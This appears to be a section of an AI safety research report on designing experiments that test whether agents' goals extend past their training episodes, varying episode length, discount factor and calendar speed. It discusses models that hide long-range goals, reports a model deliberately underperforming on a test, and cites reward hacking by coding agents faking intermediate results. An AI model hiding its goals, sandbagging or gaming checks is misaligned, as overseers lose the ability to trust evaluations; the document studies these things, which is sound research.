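The arguments make different predictions for the agent in the trade test (100-step episodes, a γ of 0.999, and 3 coins later against 1 now). Each column changes one feature of its training, and the numbers give the longest wait it accepts, in steps:

| If this is right | Episodes of 200 steps | γ of 0.99 | Many penalized trades that pay after the episode |
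|---|---|---|---|
| Goals stay inside the training horizon | Longest wait rises from 100 steps to 200 | Stays at 100 | Stays at 100 |
| Goals have no default limit | Accepts every wait | Accepts every wait | Stops at the end of the episode |
| Long tasks build far-sighted habits | More agents wait past the end | Somewhat fewer do | Fewer do |
| Discounting continues past the boundary | Stays at 1,098 | Falls from 1,098 to 109 | Stops at the end of the episode |
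| Training favours far-sighted models that hide | Seems to stop at the end | Seems to stop at the end | Seems to stop at the end |
| The agent seeks reward on the current episode | Waits until the current episode ends | Waits until the current episode ends | Waits until the current episode ends |

Researchers can vary the discount factor γ to tell whether an agent's goal extends past the episode with continued discounting or without limit. They can vary episode length to distinguish both of these from a goal that stays within the episode. These comparisons need only small agents, which researchers can train in large numbers.

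Sample size matters most for the habits argument, because that argument concerns how often long-range goals arise, not exactly where they end. Suppose 10% of agents trained on short episodes wait past the boundary, and 20% of those trained on long ones do. Researchers would need about 200 agents of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training that many is realistic for agents in a maze but very expensive for language models.

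A model that seeks reward only within its current episode can look like an agent with no time limit. If the test world lasts 5,000 steps, the model may treat all 5,000 as its current episode and accept any wait that ends within them. Researchers could therefore test whether it gives up immediate reward for reward later in the same episode, reward in its next episode, or reward to a copy running at the same time. An on-episode reward seeker should do so only for reward later in the same episode. A model that also gives up reward for the copy, but not for its own next episode, would have a broad notion of self and a short horizon.

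Researchers cannot tell from a model's choices alone whether its goal stops within the training horizon or it is hiding a longer-range goal, since both kinds of model turn down the same trades. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes changing what a model believes about its graders' power instead. A model that wants reward for its own sake should not care whether the graders can interfere with its long-term plans, while one that seeks reward to protect those plans should behave differently once it believes they cannot. But planting such beliefs can have unintended effects. When the same researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that a high test score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities, it sometimes concluded that they had already done so and deliberately did badly to match.

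Experiments on small agents can test whether how far ahead their goals reach depends on episode length, the discount factor or neither, but they leave open whether a more capable model would conceal a longer-term goal.

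## What studies that vary task length have found

A single agent whose goal reaches past the end of its training episodes shows only that this can happen. Suppose an agent trained on 100-step episodes will give up one coin now for three coins that arrive up to 300 steps later, but won't wait longer. Researchers could train more agents on episodes of 50, 200 and 400 steps and measure the longest wait each one accepts. If the goal always reaches three times the episode length, the longest waits should be 150, 600 and 1,200 steps. If it always reaches 200 steps past the end of the episode, they should be 250, 400 and 600. If its reach doesn't depend on episode length, they should all be 300.

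Testing several task lengths works like a dose-response study. A steady change across the lengths is less likely to be an accident of one training run, and its slope can be used to predict results at untested lengths.

Testing only two discount factors is often not enough. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right-hand path gives no points at first, then gives 50, then takes 50 away. With a discount factor of γ, the return from going right is 50γ − 50γ², which is highest when γ is 0.5. The best policy is to go left when γ is very low, right when it is intermediate, and left when it is very high. If going left gave 5 points immediately, for example, going right would be better only when γ was between about 0.11 and 0.89. A researcher who compared only 0.1 and 0.9 would see the agent go left both times and might conclude that γ made no difference.

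In 2023, Carlsmith proposed varying episode length to see how the "horizon of concern" of a model without situational awareness generalizes. He also wanted to know whether further training could keep the goal within a chosen horizon, and how a model's sense of time carries over from one environment to another. He thought researchers could adapt existing experiments on goal misgeneralization for this purpose fairly easily.

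No published study seems to have varied episode length and then measured what the trained models prefer beyond their training horizon. Researchers have varied task length, goal distance and the discount factor, but they have measured how well agents perform.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a set-up close to the one Carlsmith had in mind. They trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per task. The agents used the language model Gemma 3 12B to click and type on WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. The researchers kept the successful attempts and trained the model to repeat them. In the test, every agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six.

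The agent with the 5-step limit improved quickly, then got worse with more training. It often stopped too early, with plenty of steps left. The agent with the 20-step limit learned much more slowly. Shen and colleagues read its attempts and found that it had initially learned to associate success with moves such as going back or trying random links.

They then ran larger experiments with fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps, and with a limit that grew from 10 to 30 during training. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed on WebArena and on WebVoyager, a test that uses 13 well-known websites:

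| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

On WebVoyager, the best and worst agents both finished training with a 30-step limit. The effect of long episodes therefore depends on what the agent learned before them, so a study that trains every agent at one fixed length could measure a different effect of episode length than one that lengthens episodes gradually.

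These agents never had to choose between a reward now and a larger one later, so stopping early does not show that their goals had a short horizon. A success earned 1 point no matter when it came. The agent with the 5-step limit also had less to learn from, because it succeeded less often and its successful attempts were shorter.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Qwen3-8B learned by imitating a stronger model's work on the command line, without any reward. The researchers cut off each example after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, and kept the model and the set of examples the same. In repeated attempts at a set of test tasks, the four agents succeeded 78, 97, 111 and 110 times. The researchers also found that agents trained on long examples sometimes kept working when they should have stopped.

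The agent trained on the shortest examples tended to give up early. This is possibly because cutting examples after 4,000 tokens removed the end of every long one, so the agent saw only quick tasks being finished. The agent trained on the longest examples took an average of 12.7 turns in successful runs, compared with 10.8 for the agent trained with a 12,000-token limit.

The choice of examples mattered at least as much as their length. Training on short examples first, then adding only the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability, raised the 16,000-token agent's successes from 110 to 126. Doubling the cut-off from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens had added 13 successes.

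OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks was more persistent than earlier models and remembered instructions less well on long runs. None of these studies included a trade-off that would distinguish greater persistence from a goal that reaches further ahead.

### Distant goals and near ones

Longer training can also make an agent worse at short tasks. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained simulated robots to reach targets, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. The "goal" in their title is a target the researchers give the robot as part of its input, so the robot does not have to form its own goal.

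The robots learned from recordings of earlier behaviour. For each moment in a recording, the training method picked a later moment and treated the situation at that point as the target. Zhou and colleagues used a discount factor, γ, to control how far ahead the target usually was. A higher γ made distant targets more common, and a γ of 1 made every later moment equally likely to be picked.

In the test, a perfect planner divided each task into nearby targets at a fixed distance, so the test stayed equally hard while the training distance changed. Robots that learned by imitation became much worse at reaching nearby targets when they had trained on distant ones. The decline was smaller for robots that learned by reinforcement, though how much smaller depended on the algorithm.

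Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how much information a target gives about the next move. A robot can move three blocks in up to six orders that all end in the same arrangement, so the final arrangement doesn't show which block to pick up first. A robot trained on such targets learns to pay less attention to them. Adding unrelated targets during training also hurt performance, which suggests that the lack of information matters more than the distance itself.

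A trade test could have a similar problem. An agent trained on long delays might respond less to a deposit box's reward, even when the reward comes soon. Researchers should include a few short waits that any competent agent would accept, and treat an agent that refuses them as badly trained rather than impatient.

*Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) varied both the training horizon and the distance to the target in testing. It used 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps for each and tested all 16 combinations. It gave the robot twice as many steps as the target's distance, so that the robot would not miss distant targets simply for lack of time. The best training horizon generally grew with the target's distance, although an exact match was not always best. In one task, where a robot pushes a block into place, these horizons lasted from one to ten seconds.

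Agents sometimes keep their skill on tasks longer than any they trained on. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) call this horizon generalization, and in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* they study how an agent that has learned to reach nearby targets could also reach distant ones. However, in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model trained on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Such an agent could not show a long goal horizon even if it had one, because it would fail at anything that takes many steps.

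### A discount factor below 1 in a language model

Few studies train language models with a γ below 1, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, which they calculate takes about 5.6 guesses.

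Lower values of γ led the model to use fewer guesses and moved it towards this strategy. As in the horizon experiment on OpenAI Five, the researchers measured how well the model played but did not test whether it would accept a smaller reward to get it sooner.

Their result does show how easily γ and episode length can substitute for each other. Liu and colleagues note that the common training method GRPO, when applied to a whole conversation, effectively fixes γ at 1. Researchers who use it have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns to make their agents efficient. If a model starts finishing quickly, researchers cannot tell from its behaviour alone which of these settings caused the change.

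### What else changes when a task gets longer

A longer task usually involves more decisions, more computation and more text to remember. It may also be harder, provide a less informative reward, and offer more chances to misbehave. Any of these differences could change how an agent behaves in a trade test without changing how far ahead its goal reaches.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* controls for difficulty most cleanly. Every version of a task had the same decision rules and required the same kind of reasoning, and only the number of actions needed for success changed. Longer sequences alone made training severely unstable, because the agents rarely found a successful sequence and the reward did not show which actions had mattered. Shortening the sequences made training stable again, and the agents trained on shorter sequences also did better on longer versions.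 So even if researchers hold difficulty constant, the agents with the longest episodes may be the worst trained.

When tasks get longer, the reward can become too rare for a model to learn from. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem became a number in the next. They rewarded the model only for the final answer. Before training, it solved 3.57% of five-problem chains, and training on those chains alone did not improve its performance on long chains. When training started with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time, the model reached 9.82%.

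Researchers can reduce this problem by giving every agent the same short, familiar tasks after training and comparing only agents that do about equally well on them. They should report how many agents they leave out at each episode length, since agents that learn well from long episodes may be unusual in other ways.

### Matching the amount of training

Researchers who vary episode length cannot keep both the number of training steps and the number of episodes the same. A million steps of training make 20,000 episodes of 50 steps but only 5,000 episodes of 200, so agents trained on the longer episodes see an episode end a quarter as often. Giving those agents 20,000 episodes as well would take four million steps, which is four times as much practice. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, 800 example actions made up 200 four-step tasks but only 50 sixteen-step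 ones. The paper includes the caveat that its longer tasks also left more and larger files for the model to keep track of.

Extra training can affect the learned goal directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that training for more than 200 million steps slightly reduced goal misgeneralization in a simple maze world. Agents with long episodes might therefore end up with goals closer to the intended one just because they trained for longer. Researchers can run the study once with equal steps and once with equal episodes, and put more trust in a slope that appears in both.

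Idle steps, in which the agent cannot act, help separate the delay of a reward from the number of decisions the agent makes. Suppose every agent makes 50 decisions in a 200-step episode. For half of the agents, the idle steps fall between a deposit and its payment, so some payments arrive well over 100 steps after the deposit. For the other half, the idle steps come after the last payment, so every payment arrives within 50 steps of its deposit.

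Both groups make the same number of decisions, use the same amount of computation and see equally long records. If only the agents with delayed payments later accept long waits, those factors cannot explain the difference. If both groups accept waits of up to 200 steps, how far ahead their goals reach may instead depend on when the environment resets.

### More chances to misbehave

Some researchers may prefer to look for signs of long-range goals in misbehaviour, such as collecting resources that the task doesn't require. Longer episodes are more likely to include misbehaviour even if the agent's tendencies stay the same. If an agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each decision, it will do so at least once in about 10% of ten-decision episodes and 63% of hundred-decision ones. Measuring the rate of misbehaviour per decision instead of per episode removes this effect.

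Longer tasks can also give agents different opportunities to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that reward hacking by coding agents grows with the size of the program they have to write. It attributes this largely to the connections between a program's parts, which multiply much faster than the tests that check individual features. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), agents worked through chains of up to seven tasks, each of which needed the results of the one before. They cheated most often by faking intermediate results to skip the earlier work, which is impossible in a one-step task. Researchers should therefore count each kind of misbehaviour separately at every length.

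The rate of misbehaviour per decision can still mislead, because one instance may lead to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of games with a built-in way to cheat. Models often needed several games to discover it, but once they had cheated, they almost always did so again. A model that first cheats in game five could therefore cheat 16 times in a 20-game series but only once in a five-game series. It would be better to compare how many models have misbehaved by their fifth game, tenth game and so on, and to analyse repeated misbehaviour separately.

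### Choices that become more random

Errors may also become less consistent as a task goes on. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested several language models many times on the same questions and tasks. They split each model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts, and defined error incoherence as variance divided by total error. This ranges from 0, when a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its errors are entirely random. In all their tests, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

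Models reason for longer about hard problems, so the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers may partly reflect the questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found the same pattern. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* replies that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, in which case the extra variety would be a property of the question. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that Hägele and colleagues blur the technical and everyday meanings of "incoherence".

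The study varied how long models worked in a test, not how long their training episodes were. But random choices would be a problem for a trade test whatever their cause. Suppose an agent usually refuses to wait more than 100 steps but accepts a longer wait by accident 5% of the time. If it gets 40 offers with longer waits, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Its longest accepted wait could then be thousands of steps. Instead of relying on that maximum, researchers should repeat each offer and find the delay at which the agent accepts half the time.

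Researchers also need to repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as the network's starting weights. In the experiments where Q-learners played against their past selves, identical settings led to cooperation in some runs and defection in others. Making forty offers to one agent shows how consistent that agent is, but not what repeating the same training would produce.

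### A design that crosses all three factors

The deposit-box world from the trade test can combine these controls. Researchers could train 24 kinds of agent, one for each combination of four episode lengths (50, 100, 200 and 400 steps), three discount factors (0.99, 0.997 and 0.999) and two calendar speeds (one or ten days per step). The learning algorithm should treat the end of each episode as final. Every box should pay out before then, and some should pay too little to be worth a long wait.

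After training, all the agents enter the same 5,000-step world and choose between 1 coin now and 3 coins later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguish the moment at which outcomes count from how much an agent values outcomes before then. The test world therefore has to end at the same time for every agent, and researchers should check that the agents have learned when it ends.

For four of the 24 combinations, leaving the calendar aside, the longest waits that agents should accept at the start of the test are:

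| What the goal does | 50 steps, γ of 0.99 | 400 steps, γ of 0.99 | 50 steps, γ of 0.999 | 400 steps, γ of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside the training horizon | 50 | 109 | 50 | 400 |
| Keeps discounting after the episode ends | 109 | 109 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| Has no default limit | Every wait | Every wait | Every wait | Every wait |
| Reaches further with practice at long tasks | Fewest agents wait longer than training rewarded | More do | Few do | Most do |

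Crossing episode length with γ matters because the effect of one can depend on the other. If goals stay inside the training horizon, longer episodes should lengthen the wait up to 400 steps when γ is 0.999, but only up to 109 steps when γ is 0.99. A researcher who trained agents only on 400-step episodes with a γ of 0.99 could not tell such a goal from one that keeps discounting after the episode ends, since both would produce a wait of 109 steps.

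Varying the number of days each step represents can test whether agents count steps or days. For example, agents trained on 100-step episodes with a γ of 0.999 might have goals that reach only as far as the length of a training episode. If they count steps, they should wait at most 100 steps, however many days each step represents. If they count days, an agent trained at ten days per step has learned a limit of 1,000 days, so it should wait up to 1,000 steps when tested at one day per step. An agent trained at one day per step should wait at most 10 steps when tested at ten days per step. γ has to stay the same per step so that only the dates change.

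The design uses agents efficiently because each one contributes to all three comparisons. With 34 agents of each kind, or 816 in total, there would be 204 for each episode length and 408 for each calendar. Having 204 agents per episode length is about enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of agents that wait longer than training rewarded.

Language models would need a smaller version of the experiment, perhaps with two episode lengths and two values of γ. They also have preferences learned from text, so researchers should give the model the same offers before and after training and measure the change. The ratio of later to immediate reward that Mráz and Shenk measured is a suitable scale, but the rewards would have to be ones that the model itself pursues.

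### From minutes to years

If the goal horizon grows in proportion to episode length, the results form a straight line with a slope of 1 on a log-log plot. If the slope is uncertain by ±0.1, a prediction for episodes r times as long as the longest in the study is uncertain by a factor of r^0.1 in either direction.

If a study's longest episodes last one week, a year is 52 times longer, and the prediction for a year could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The longest horizon in the block-pushing task was ten seconds. A year is about three million times longer than that, so the prediction could be wrong by a factor of about 4.5. Errors of this size are tolerable, but these estimates hold only if the line stays straight out to a year.

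The chained mathematics problems show that results on short tasks can be a poor guide to results on long ones. Before training, the model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 69% of two-problem chains, 57% of three-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains. It actually solved 35%, 20% and 3.57%, so the prediction for five-problem chains was too high by a factor of 11. Motwani and colleagues think that long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which single problems do not reveal. Goals could change just as unexpectedly when tasks become long enough to require new abilities.

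How far researchers have to extrapolate also depends on whether agents measure time in decisions or in simulated days. If they measure it in decisions, reaching a year may not require much extrapolation. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, at most 15 times the number of decisions in a 400-step episode. If they measure it in simulated days, researchers can include a full year in the experiment, since it takes only 37 steps at ten days per step. Researchers would still have to show that a model treats a simulated year like a real one.

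The slope alone is not enough, because it can be zero for opposite reasons. If agents wait 109 steps after every kind of training, longer episodes have not made their goals reach further ahead. The slope is also zero if agents always accept every wait offered, but in that case even the shortest episodes have produced goals with no visible limit.

Researchers also can't use the slope measured in small agents to predict how goal horizon will vary with episode length once a model understands that it is in training. Longer tasks may help a model reach that understanding, for example by giving it more opportunities to learn about its surroundings. The relation between episode length and goal horizon could then change within the range of episode lengths that matters most, and the model might begin to hide the change.

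Researchers can at least test how well their line extrapolates to task lengths they can train on. They could fit it to agents trained on tasks of 50, 100 and 200 steps, publish predictions for 400 and 3,200, and only then train agents at those lengths. If the prediction fails at 3,200 steps, they have little reason to trust the same line for a year.
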